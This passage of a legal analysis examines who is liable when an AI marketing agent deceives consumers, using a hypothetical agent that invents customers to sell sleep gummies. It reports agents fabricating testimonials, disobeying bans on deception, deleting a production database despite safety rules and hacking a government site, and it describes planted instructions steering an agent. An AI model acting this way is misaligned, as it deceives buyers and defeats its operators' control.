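The seller must also have made or caused the misleading statement, which is the requirement a deployer has most reason to dispute. Nobody at the gummy company wrote the comments or knew about them. But Section 5 directs the FTC to stop companies "using" deceptive practices, and a company that runs software to sell its product is, in a fairly ordinary sense, using what the software publishes. Section 12 of the same Act is more explicit. It bans disseminating false advertisements for food, drugs and certain other products, or causing them to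 be disseminated. This includes advertisements for sleep gummies sold as a supplement.

"Cause" must mean more than contributing, because otherwise the company that trained the AI model would also be liable for every comment. The seller did much more than contribute, since it started the campaign, set the target, paid the costs, received the money from each sale and could have stopped the agent at any time.

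### The rule on advertisers and their endorsers

The Endorsement Guides apply the same approach to people a seller pays to promote its products. Advertisers are liable for misleading or unsubstantiated statements in endorsements, sometimes even when the endorser is not (eCFR, *§ 255.1 General considerations*).

In one of the examples there, a skin-care company hires an influencer to review a body lotion. The company doesn't mention skin conditions in anything it provides, but the influencer says the lotion cures eczema. The company is liable if it lacks adequate evidence for that claim. A gummy seller that gave its agent no instructions about health claims is in nearly the same position.

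In another example, a drug company shows a dermatologist a favourable study and withholds a better one that found no benefit. The dermatologist then calls the product "clinically proven". The company is liable for the claim, but the dermatologist is not, because she had no reason to doubt it. An advertiser can therefore be liable for a statement by someone who did nothing wrong, so a seller should not be able to avoid liability by arguing that its software did not intend to deceive anyone.

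During the 2023 revision, one commenter called this unreasonable and wanted advertisers to be liable only for endorsers under contract, and only if the advertiser had ordered a false claim or failed to instruct its endorsers and correct known problems. The FTC disagreed and said it expects advertisers to be responsible for their endorsers and to monitor them.

The Guides are not binding and do not discuss AI agents, so this is an argument from analogy. The analogy is strong because a company controls its own software more closely than it controls a freelance influencer. A seller could object that an influencer is more likely to understand an instruction and has a reputation to lose, but those differences are reasons to supervise software more closely than people.

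The FTC enforces the rule less strictly than it is written. Its staff tell advertisers that one rogue influencer is unlikely to lead to a case if the company has a reasonable programme of training, monitoring and compliance, and that health products may need more supervision than fashion. A seller with 40 fictional customers and no monitoring would struggle to qualify for this leniency.

### Ferguson's remarks of September 2026

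At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He rejected the idea that companies can blame their agents. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as promising to resist the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct". Ferguson said companies had announced that their agents broke loose, even though the audit trails showed that the agents had followed instructions.

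Most of Ferguson's remarks were about AI developers and hacking. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presents them as a warning to businesses that use agents, which is a fair inference, since in the hammer analogy Ferguson would punish the user, not the manufacturer.

However, Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court decision backs the chairman's speech. The chairman has a large say in which cases the FTC brings, but judges decide whether the law supports them. The agency's position can also change quickly. In September 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. It set the order aside in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

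The hammer comparison works best when a company tells an agent to do something wrong and the agent does it. It fits the gummy seller less well, because the seller asked only for 1,000 sales. It fits even less well in a case Brinsa describes, where the agent broke its owner's rules, which a hammer cannot do. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds, although PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. Brinsa still holds the people involved responsible, because the agent used a credential they had left within its reach.

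Two law professors think existing law has gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, cites a Bloomberg report in which Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anybody being legally responsible. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes similar testimony by Paul Ohm to a Senate subcommittee. Ohm's example was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer.

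These doubts are reasonable for laws that require intent. If the gummy agent broke into a rival's website to delete its reviews, prosecutors might struggle to convict anyone who had not asked it to. The doubts are much less reasonable for Section 5. The bills that Stanciuc mentions would also do little to change the gummy seller's position, since they deal with the liability of AI developers.

### Tool or employee

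Courts can hold a deployer responsible for its agent's messages in two ways. They can treat the agent as a tool, like a printing press or an automatic dialler, so that whatever it publishes counts as published by the deployer. Or they can extend the rules that make people responsible for their human agents and employees.

The second approach can only be an analogy. As Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain, a human agent agrees to act under someone else's control and faces penalties for misbehaving, and neither is true of software. With that caveat, three rules could apply:

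- **Actual authority** covers what the principal (the person the agent acts for) told the agent to do. It includes implied authority, meaning whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task.
- **Apparent authority** covers what outsiders reasonably believe the agent may do, because of something the principal said or did.
- **Scope of employment** covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* states the rule without any requirement that the employer be at fault.

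Riedl and Desai illustrate actual authority with an agent who must send a document overnight. If the principal doesn't name a courier, the agent may choose one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent has to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the loss has to fall on the principal or a third party, such as a customer.

It hardly matters which approach a court takes while the agent follows its instructions. If the seller has forbidden deception and the agent invents customers anyway, the results differ:

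| Approach | Effect of the seller's ban | Is the seller liable for a persona's false testimonial? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as tool | The statement is still the seller's, though the ban may help to show that the seller took care | Yes, unless the claim requires proof of carelessness and the seller was careful |
| Actual authority | The agent had no authority to deceive | No |
| Apparent authority | None, if outsiders did not know about the ban | Probably not, because readers think the persona has nothing to do with the seller |
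| Scope of employment | Usually none, if the agent was doing its job and serving the seller | Yes |

Apparent authority works well as a basis for liability when a chatbot uses the brand's name, but it works badly for sockpuppets, because a reader who takes a persona for an ordinary customer does not believe that the persona speaks for the company. A seller could then benefit from hiding its involvement, a perverse result that the other approaches avoid.

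The legal doctrine of scope of employment is the closest fit for an agent that disobeys its instructions. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus, although his employer had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The employer was still liable because the driver was competing for passengers on its behalf. Employers can escape liability when employees act for their own purposes, but a marketing agent that invents customers is pursuing the sales target it was given.

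Under Section 5, a company is responsible for its human salespeople's misrepresentations even if it tried to prevent them, as a federal appeals court held in *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954). Unless judges see a reason to treat software more favourably than sales staff, forbidding its agent to deceive customers will not protect the gummy company from an FTC order. Whether the agent is treated as a tool or an employee matters more in private lawsuits, where a customer may have to prove negligence.

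### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a company's automated statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after travel.

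Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for a refund six days after the conversation. Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is often misattributed to the airline. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

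This is the tool approach, but Moffatt also had to prove that Air Canada was careless, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no representative, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked and did not file the contract terms it relied on. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and only superficially analysed, though he expected many similar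 cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The tribunal's reasoning would cover a "sleep adviser" chatbot on the gummy seller's own website. It applies less easily to 600 comments on someone else's forum, and the tribunal did not need to decide whether a careful company would have been liable.

A German decision of September 2025 is closer to the forum comments because it concerned a social media post. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction and treated the post as xAI's own statement because xAI ran the account.

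Four months earlier, OpenAI had won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The court found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken this as fact, given the warnings about errors, and that Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI's precautions helped its defence because American defamation law requires fault, but they would help much less under Section 5. The defendants in both cases had built the AI they ran, so it remains unclear how a court would treat a seller that rents its agent.

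### Testing the defences

California and Utah have abolished the simplest defence, which is to blame the AI. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the law as "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

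The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prevents anyone accused of breaking a law that the state's consumer-protection division enforces from using the defence that generative AI made the statement or did the act. However, its definition of generative AI covers only systems designed to simulate conversation with a consumer, so a seller might argue that it excludes software that posts reviews and never replies to anyone. The statute only removes a defence, and it does not govern FTC cases under Section 5.

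A deployer might argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do. This defence can matter in a negligence case, but the FTC does not have to prove foreseeability to show deception. The defence is also weak for the gummy campaign. AI Village's agents had publicly invented testimonials and user numbers in 2025 while pursuing goals no more dishonest than "sell gummies", and a budget of 50 cents per sale leaves an agent few honest ways to reach its target. The defence is stronger when the harm has little to do with marketing, such as the imagined break-in at a rival's website.

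An express ban on deception is useful evidence but not a defence. The Guides say that good-faith guidance, monitoring and correction make an enforcement action less likely but are "not a safe harbor". A written rule alone deserves limited credit because an agent can break it, as happened in the PocketOS incident. A seller that also checked the forum and removed false comments within a day would have a much better case for leniency.

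Hijacking by an outsider is the best of these defences because it can defeat the claim that the seller caused the statement. Suppose a hacker takes over the gummy agent's accounts and uses them to advertise a fake cryptocurrency. The seller did not start the campaign, does not profit from it and may be a victim itself. The hacker who took control of Doublespeed's phones could have done the same kind of thing to Doublespeed's clients.

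The defence is weaker if the outsider only influences the seller's own campaign. A stranger can plant instructions or false information in the web pages and messages an agent reads, as viewers did when they told the AI Village agents about an imaginary craze for bear merchandise. If a planted message leads the gummy agent to claim that a hospital recommends the product, the seller still published the claim and gained the sales. The seller would need records of where the claim came from. Even after a complete takeover, the seller has some exposure because the FTC can treat careless security as an unfair practice. It is also exposed if it discovers the takeover and leaves the posts online.

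A hobbyist with no business may have a complete defence to an FTC case. The FTC acknowledged in 2023 that its jurisdiction is limited to commercial speech, so it cannot act against someone who buys fake followers out of vanity. Someone who sets an agent to praise a favourite brand of gummies, with no tie to the seller and nothing to gain, is probably outside Section 5 too. The defence applies only where there is no commerce, so operating on a small scale or not having been paid yet is not enough. An iLands user whose agent offers a five-page game adventure for sale is a seller, and someone who earns commission on gummy sales is advertising them.

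### Personal liability of owners and managers

The people who run a company can be held personally responsible for its deceptive practices. In *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a case about deceptive telephone sales of holiday packages, a federal appeals court set out the test that many courts now use. Once the FTC proves its case against the company, it can obtain an order against an individual who took part in the deceptive practice or had authority to control it. Being active in the business and making company policy are evidence of control.

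To make the individual pay money, the FTC must also prove that the person knew about the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to whether the statements were true, or was aware that fraud was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. It does not have to prove that the person intended to defraud anyone.

The owner of a three-person gummy company almost certainly has authority to control its marketing agent. The marketing manager who wrote the agent's goal and connected it to the forum may have both control and direct involvement. An investor who never discusses advertising has neither. The knowledge test is harder to apply. If owners never open the forum because they trust the software, they may only be negligent, which does not meet the test. Owners who receive a weekly report listing 40 customer accounts, know that the company has no such customers and ask no questions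 are much closer to deliberate avoidance.

The FTC often names individuals as well as companies. In testimony to Congress, the FTC (2026) counted 175 telemarketing actions against 575 companies and 449 individuals. It has also named individuals in endorsement cases, including one against the tea company Teami and its owners. An earlier settlement involved CSGO Lotto, a gambling site whose owners promoted it online without disclosing their ownership. According to Cooley's *FTC Gives New Guidance on Paid Social Media Influencers* (2017), violations of that order would expose both the company and its owners to penalties of more than $40,000 a day. Binding the owners is especially important with small online sellers, because an order against the company alone would do little to stop the same people from selling the same products under a new name.

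### Three versions of the gummy seller's instructions

In the original example, the seller's instructions do not mention deception. The company is liable under Section 5 for the comments, the fake reviews and the disguised website, and under the parts of the Review Rule that do not require knowledge. The FTC could also obtain an order against the owner, who controlled the campaign. Whether the owner has to pay depends on what the agent's reports showed and whether anyone read them. A customer suing for negligence could point out that the company let an agent sell a health product without supervision and gave it no rules about health claims.

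Suppose instead that the seller had written, "Do not invent customers, and do not make any claim that is not on the label." If the agent ignored this, the seller would still be liable for the same messages. The instruction would make it harder to prove that the owner knew about the deception, and it would help the seller defend against any claim that depends on carelessness. It would help less as time passed. After one bad comment, the seller could plausibly say that it had taken precautions and the software failed. After a month and 600 comments that anyone could have found with a search, the FTC could argue that the owner was indifferent to whether the agent obeyed.

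If the seller had told the agent to pose as satisfied customers, every approach would lead to liability. The agent would have had actual authority, and whoever wrote the instruction would have knowingly taken part in the deception. The instruction would also supply the intent that California's bot law requires, and could expose its author to prosecution for fraud.

Real instructions may be less clear than these. "Sound like a real person who loves the product" could be a request for a friendlier tone on the brand's own account or for fake customers. If the agent invents customers, the company is liable whichever was meant. Whether the manager who typed the instruction is also liable may depend on the rest of the instructions and on what the manager did after seeing the first comments.

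## Liability of agencies, software makers, AI developers and platforms

Several other companies may have helped the gummy seller's 40 invented customers reach a sleep forum: an agency, the maker of the marketing software, the developer of the AI model and the forum. The seller's liability does not excuse them. But the less a company had to do with the words a customer reads, the more the FTC or the customer generally has to prove about what it knew.

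### Agencies and influencers

An agency that the seller hires to run the agent is also a deployer. It sets the goal, controls the accounts and can stop the posts, so it is liable for much the same reasons as the seller. The two companies can agree by contract which of them will pay, but that does not bind the FTC.

An agency that only hires and directs other people has a better defence. Under the Endorsement Guides, advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers may be liable for helping to create or spread endorsements they know or should know are deceptive. They may also be liable if they hire endorsers who do not disclose that they are paid.

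Human influencers are responsible for their own posts. An influencer who posts the agent's line about taking the gummies every night for a month, but hasn't yet received the jar, knows the line is false. An influencer who repeats a claim about clinical trials and has no reason to doubt it faces much less legal risk. FTC staff say they usually focus on advertisers and agencies, but may act against an endorser who ignores warnings.

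### Affiliate networks and *FTC v. LeadClick*

An affiliate is an independent marketer who earns a commission for each customer they send to a seller. Affiliates are liable for false claims on their own pages. It is harder to decide when the company that manages them is also liable.

The leading decision is *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), from the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. LeadClick ran an affiliate network with eight to ten staff. Its biggest client, LeanSpa, sold weight-loss and colon-cleanse products and typically paid LeadClick $35 to $45 for each person who enrolled in a free trial. LeadClick passed 80 to 90 percent of that to the affiliate and kept the rest.

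Some affiliates advertised on fake news sites, where invented reporters claimed to have tested the products and invented readers praised them. An FTC investigator found 24 identifiable affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 consumers through the network, and all of them were fake news sites.

LeadClick had not built the sites and argued that only the people who wrote the false statements were liable. The court held instead that a company is liable if it knows about a deception and either takes part in it directly or has the authority to control it and lets it continue. As in other Section 5 cases, the FTC does not have to prove intent.

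LeadClick had done both. Its staff recruited affiliates with fake news sites, and one employee told an affiliate that "News Style landers are totally fine". When another affiliate considered removing the fake reporter's photograph, an employee advised him to keep it and add the word "advertorial". An employee also suggested that a claim of losing 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would sound more realistic than a larger figure. LeadClick's standard contract also required affiliates to submit their pages for approval.

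LeadClick objected that this amounted to liability for aiding and abetting, which the FTC Act does not mention. The court replied that LeadClick was liable for its own conduct, and left open whether the Act also covers aiding and abetting. The distinction is narrow, since most people would call recruiting, paying and editing a form of help. But the knowledge requirement protects a network that does not know what its affiliates are publishing.

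If an agency manages 200 affiliates, each with its own AI agent, and never looks at what they post, it could argue that it did not know about any deception. The FTC could point to the "should know" standard in the Guides, but the Guides are not binding, and the LeadClick test requires at least some knowledge. The agency's tracking data would probably weaken its defence, because the agency has to record which affiliate sent each customer in order to pay commissions, and it can easily use those records to find the pages that produce the most sales.

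### The means-and-instrumentalities theory

The FTC can use the means-and-instrumentalities theory to hold a software maker liable under Section 5 even if the maker has no affiliates and no role in any campaign. Under this theory, supplying others with the tools for deception is itself deceptive.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the theory to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). A clothing manufacturer had falsely labelled its products as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible because it had given the shops the means to deceive their customers.

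In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, from the Rytr case, the agency lists three situations in which the theory may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows or has reason to know that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

### The Rytr case

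Rytr sold an AI writing service with more than 40 tools for text such as emails, job descriptions and song lyrics. One tool, "Testimonial & Review", turned a few keywords into a review. A subscription for unlimited text cost $29 a month. In September 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to issue a complaint against Rytr and accept a proposed settlement.

The FTC majority's main concern was the details the tool made up. Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong* describes an example from the complaint in which a short prompt about dog shampoo produced a paragraph praising the smell, the reduced shedding and the shine of the dog's coat. Nobody had reported any of this. The majority alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false for the people who posted them. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC also alleged that some subscribers had generated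 tens of thousands of reviews.

The FTC concluded that Rytr's tool had "no or de minimis legitimate use". It accused the company of supplying the means to deceive and of engaging in an unfair practice. The final consent order of December 2024 banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. He pointed out that the complaint did not identify any published review generated by Rytr. He argued that a real customer could use the tool for a first draft and correct the details. If a possible illegal use were enough for liability, he added, the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards would be breaking the law too.

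Ferguson said he might have supported the complaint if the tool really had no legitimate use. For a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses, he wanted proof that the supplier knew or had reason to know what the customer would do with it. He cited *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company and did nothing when it learned that the company was using the name to mislead buyers. He also thought the complaint raised First Amendment concerns because the tool helps people speak.

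The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent. By then Ferguson was chairman, and he and Mark Meador were the only commissioners who took part. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to review its existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the first FTC action to carry out that instruction.

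The FTC also gave legal reasons. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material, the tool had honest uses, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using its reviews to deceive people. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint did not show that consumers were likely to be injured or that any injury outweighed the tool's benefits. The FTC reasoned that an order that corrected no violation could only be a burden.

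Ferguson's view of the older cases is persuasive, but his comparison with pencils is weaker. Unlike a pencil maker, which cannot see what its customers write, Rytr had records of how many reviews each subscriber generated. It is hard to imagine an honest reason for one person to write ten thousand reviews. The FTC answered in 2025 that it had not stated in the complaint whether anyone had published them.

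That answer would help the maker of a marketing agent less. Rytr's customers had to copy each review and post it themselves, but an agent posts its own comments, and a vendor that runs the agent on its servers may have a log of every account and comment. The FTC would still have to show that the vendor had reason to know the comments were deceptive, and a log of 40 first-person recovery stories from a single customer's agent would be strong evidence of that.

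No court ruled on the Rytr complaint, so a future Commission could try the 2024 theory again. It would have to persuade a judge that the precedents on knowledge do not apply.

### What toolmakers can still be liable for

The set-aside order leaves the theory in place for products designed to deceive. Lekas, writing for a software industry association, quotes 2024 FTC chair Lina Khan's example of a developer who knew or should have known that scammers would use its tool for making deepfakes of tax officials. He considers that example consistent with the traditional theory because the tool, unlike Rytr's, was designed to enable deception.

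The table applies the FTC's current position to four products.

| Product | Honest uses | Is the maker likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot that will write a fake review if asked | Very many | Only if it knows or has reason to know that a particular customer is using it to deceive |
| A tool that drafts reviews from keywords | Some, such as helping real customers | The same, though very heavy use by one account could be a warning sign |
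| A marketing agent supplied with ready-made praise from fictional buyers | Probably some, without the false praise | Yes, because the maker wrote the deceptive material |
| An agent sold to fill forums with invented customers | Hard to think of any | Yes, because it is inherently deceptive |

A vendor's own advertising can therefore decide the case, since "forty happy customers by Friday" describes an illegal tool rather than a general one that "writes posts in your brand's voice." Doublespeed, the phone-farm company, faces more risk than an ordinary toolmaker because its staff edit some of the content. If they knew that clients were posing as independent consumers, the FTC could treat Doublespeed as a direct participant, like LeadClick.

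Telemarketing has a clearer rule. Under the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, a company may not give substantial help to a seller or telemarketer if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that they are breaking certain parts of the Rule. A vendor of AI voice agents can violate the Rule this way even if its product is lawful when others use it.

### Whether the user or the vendor acted

A software maker may also argue that the agent's actions are the customer's, not the software maker's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted a version of this argument in August 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because the assistant in Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon for users.

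According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the appeals court reversed a preliminary injunction that a trial judge had granted Amazon. The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and found that the user had accessed Amazon's servers, partly because information from the screen passed through the user's own device. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

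The maker of the gummy seller's software could cite this decision to argue that the seller alone posted the comments. But the hacking law concerns who accessed a computer, whereas the FTC can find several companies responsible for one deception. The law firm Shumaker points out that the court set no general rule for attributing an AI agent's acts and relied on how this particular system worked. A vendor would have more trouble making the argument if its agent ran entirely on its servers and posted through accounts it had opened. Another firm, ZwillGen, quotes the court's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on the subject.

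### Developers of the underlying model

The company that trained the model may not even know that the gummies exist, and its model has many lawful uses, so the FTC would normally have to prove that the company knew or had reason to know what the gummy seller was doing.

A practical argument for holding developers responsible anyway is that they can train a model to refuse to invent customers, which would affect thousands of agents at once. Developers also have public notice of the problem, since the AI Village agents invented testimonials without being asked. But a model often has no way to verify that a customer in its instructions exists, and the same text could be fraud in a forum and harmless in a novel. A developer can also know that some users will deceive people without knowing which ones will.

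That difference could disappear if the developer's own monitoring flags the gummy account for posting fake testimonials and the developer keeps serving it. A rule based on actual knowledge could therefore discourage developers from monitoring. Extending the rule to what developers have reason to know makes them less likely to avoid monitoring, but leaves them less certain about how much they must check.

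Usage policies have a limited effect on liability. The large developers generally forbid customers to use their models for fraud or deception and can suspend those who do, which helps a developer show that it did not encourage the gummy campaign. But the policy is a contract with the customer, and a person who bought the gummies is not a party to it. If the developer publicly promises that its model will never write fake reviews, that promise is a separate claim that can be deceptive.

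The other route is product liability, under which a manufacturer in most US states can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after a teenager's suicide. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

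A misleading gummy advertisement usually injures nobody, but the buyer loses $30 on something that does not work. Lawyers call a loss of money without injury or property damage "pure economic loss". Product-liability law generally leaves such losses to contract and consumer-protection law, partly because one statement can lead an almost unlimited number of people to lose money. A product-liability claim against the software maker also fits poorly because the buyer's complaint is about the gummies, not about a defect in the software.

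Negligence claims face a similar barrier, though courts apply it unevenly. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a case about fraudulent investment advertisements, a California federal court let a negligence claim for lost money proceed because the parties' contract did not cover the conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a law professor's commentary on the decision, suggests that this was a mistake because California's limit on such claims also applies when the parties have no contract.

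### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their own legislation, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

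The injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model developer could be liable together with the company that built an agent on its model.

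However, the Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also does not cover pure economic loss, so a buyer in Dublin cannot use it to recover the price of useless gummies from the developer.

The answer could change if someone got hurt. Suppose the agent tells a forum member that the gummies are safe with her epilepsy medicine, and she has a seizure. She could argue that software is defective if it gives confident medical advice without any basis. The developer could reply that the deployer chose a general model to sell a health product. It could also point out that the Directive does not treat information as a product, so she would have to show a fault in how the software worked.

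The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore governs any negligence claim for lost money, and some countries allow such claims more readily than others.

### Platforms and Section 230

In the US, the sleep forum is the best protected of all the companies involved. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally stops courts from treating an online service, or someone who uses one, as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else wrote. As the Second Circuit explained in LeadClick's case, a defendant has to meet three conditions:

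- It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a message board.
- Someone else provided the content.
- The claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that content.

The forum meets all three conditions for the 600 comments. Courts have mostly held that a platform keeps the protection even if it leaves posts up after a complaint. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly.

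Section 230 does not protect the gummy seller, because the seller's own software wrote the comments. LeadClick did not qualify either, because the court found that it had helped develop the deceptive pages and that the FTC was holding it liable for its own conduct rather than for publishing other people's words. Goldman worries in *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?* that the second argument could free consumer-protection agencies from Section 230 altogether. A regulator could describe almost any decision to leave a post online as the platform's own deceptive conduct.

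A platform can also lose Section 230 protection by making a promise to its users. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), another case about scam advertisements, the Ninth Circuit held that the statute did not block claims that Meta had broken its contract with users. But in *Bouck*, the judge dismissed the contract claim because Meta's terms only expressed an aim to reduce fraud and did not commit it to any specific action.

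### When the platform's AI writes the advertisement

*Bouck* matters most for advertisements that a platform's own AI helps to write. The plaintiffs lost money on shares in a Chinese company after scammers advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers used Meta's advertising tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which generates text and images to make an advertisement more effective. At least 86 versions of the advertisements used the likeness of a well-known market analyst.

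Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied the illegal content. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on that basis. He described an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool added its own lines, including one about breaking the cycle of living from paycheck to paycheck. The judge wrote that the scammers may have inspired such language, but that it was "still the creation of Meta".

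Meta also argued that it did not know what the advertisements contained because it relied heavily on automated review. The judge rejected this argument too, because Meta had chosen to have software do the review. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, finds this part of the ruling superficial because the judge never explained when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge.

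On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved a similar fraud. The plaintiffs in that case alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had written them. Under these two decisions, a platform keeps its protection when it promotes someone else's false statement, but may lose it when its AI adds a false statement.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June 2026, when the judge held that a federal securities law barred their state-law claims because they were now blaming Meta's own statements for their purchase of shares. Another judge in the same district dismissed two similar cases on that ground in July. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the *Suddeth* plaintiffs filed a new complaint and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp group chats. Law360's *Meta Nears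 Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* says that the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling".

The securities law would not help a platform in a dispute about gummies. Suppose the seller asks Meta's tool for a sleep advertisement, and the tool adds "asleep in twenty minutes, guaranteed". A buyer could rely on the reasoning in *Bouck* to argue that Section 230 does not bar the claim, but would still have to prove an underlying claim such as negligence or aiding fraud. Other judges do not have to follow *Bouck*, which is a trial court's decision at an early stage of the case. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note that the judge could have reached the same result on the narrower ground that Meta's tool contributed to the advertisements.

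The same reasoning would make it hard for an AI developer to rely on Section 230. Goldman reads *Bouck* as suggesting that the law does not protect new text generated by a model, but may still protect text that merely repeats what a user supplied.

Defending these cases has also become more expensive. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it protection under Section 230. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will have to go through long lawsuits before they can challenge such a ruling. A forum that only hosted the gummy comments should still win at the first hearing, but a small operator might delete honest posts rather than risk a long lawsuit.

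### Agents with no findable deployer

Most agents that seem to have no owner probably have a hidden one. Someone paid for the model, rented a server and receives the money from sales. The owner is easier to find when the agent sells a physical product, such as gummies, because someone has to manufacture and ship it.

A deployer who forgets about an agent is still responsible for it. If the gummy seller abandons the campaign and the agent keeps posting, the seller is responsible because it started the campaign and can still stop it. If the company has closed, the FTC may be able to act against the people who controlled it.

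Liability is harder to enforce when an agent earns its own running costs. Such an agent might sell a digital product, take payment in cryptocurrency and buy more computing power with the proceeds, years after the person who launched it has disappeared. That person would be liable for the agent's false advertisements but could not be found and sued. The hosting company and the model's developer may be the only identifiable parties, and neither is likely to be liable before it learns of the deception. Telling them about it may therefore do more good than a lawsuit, because either could shut the agent down.

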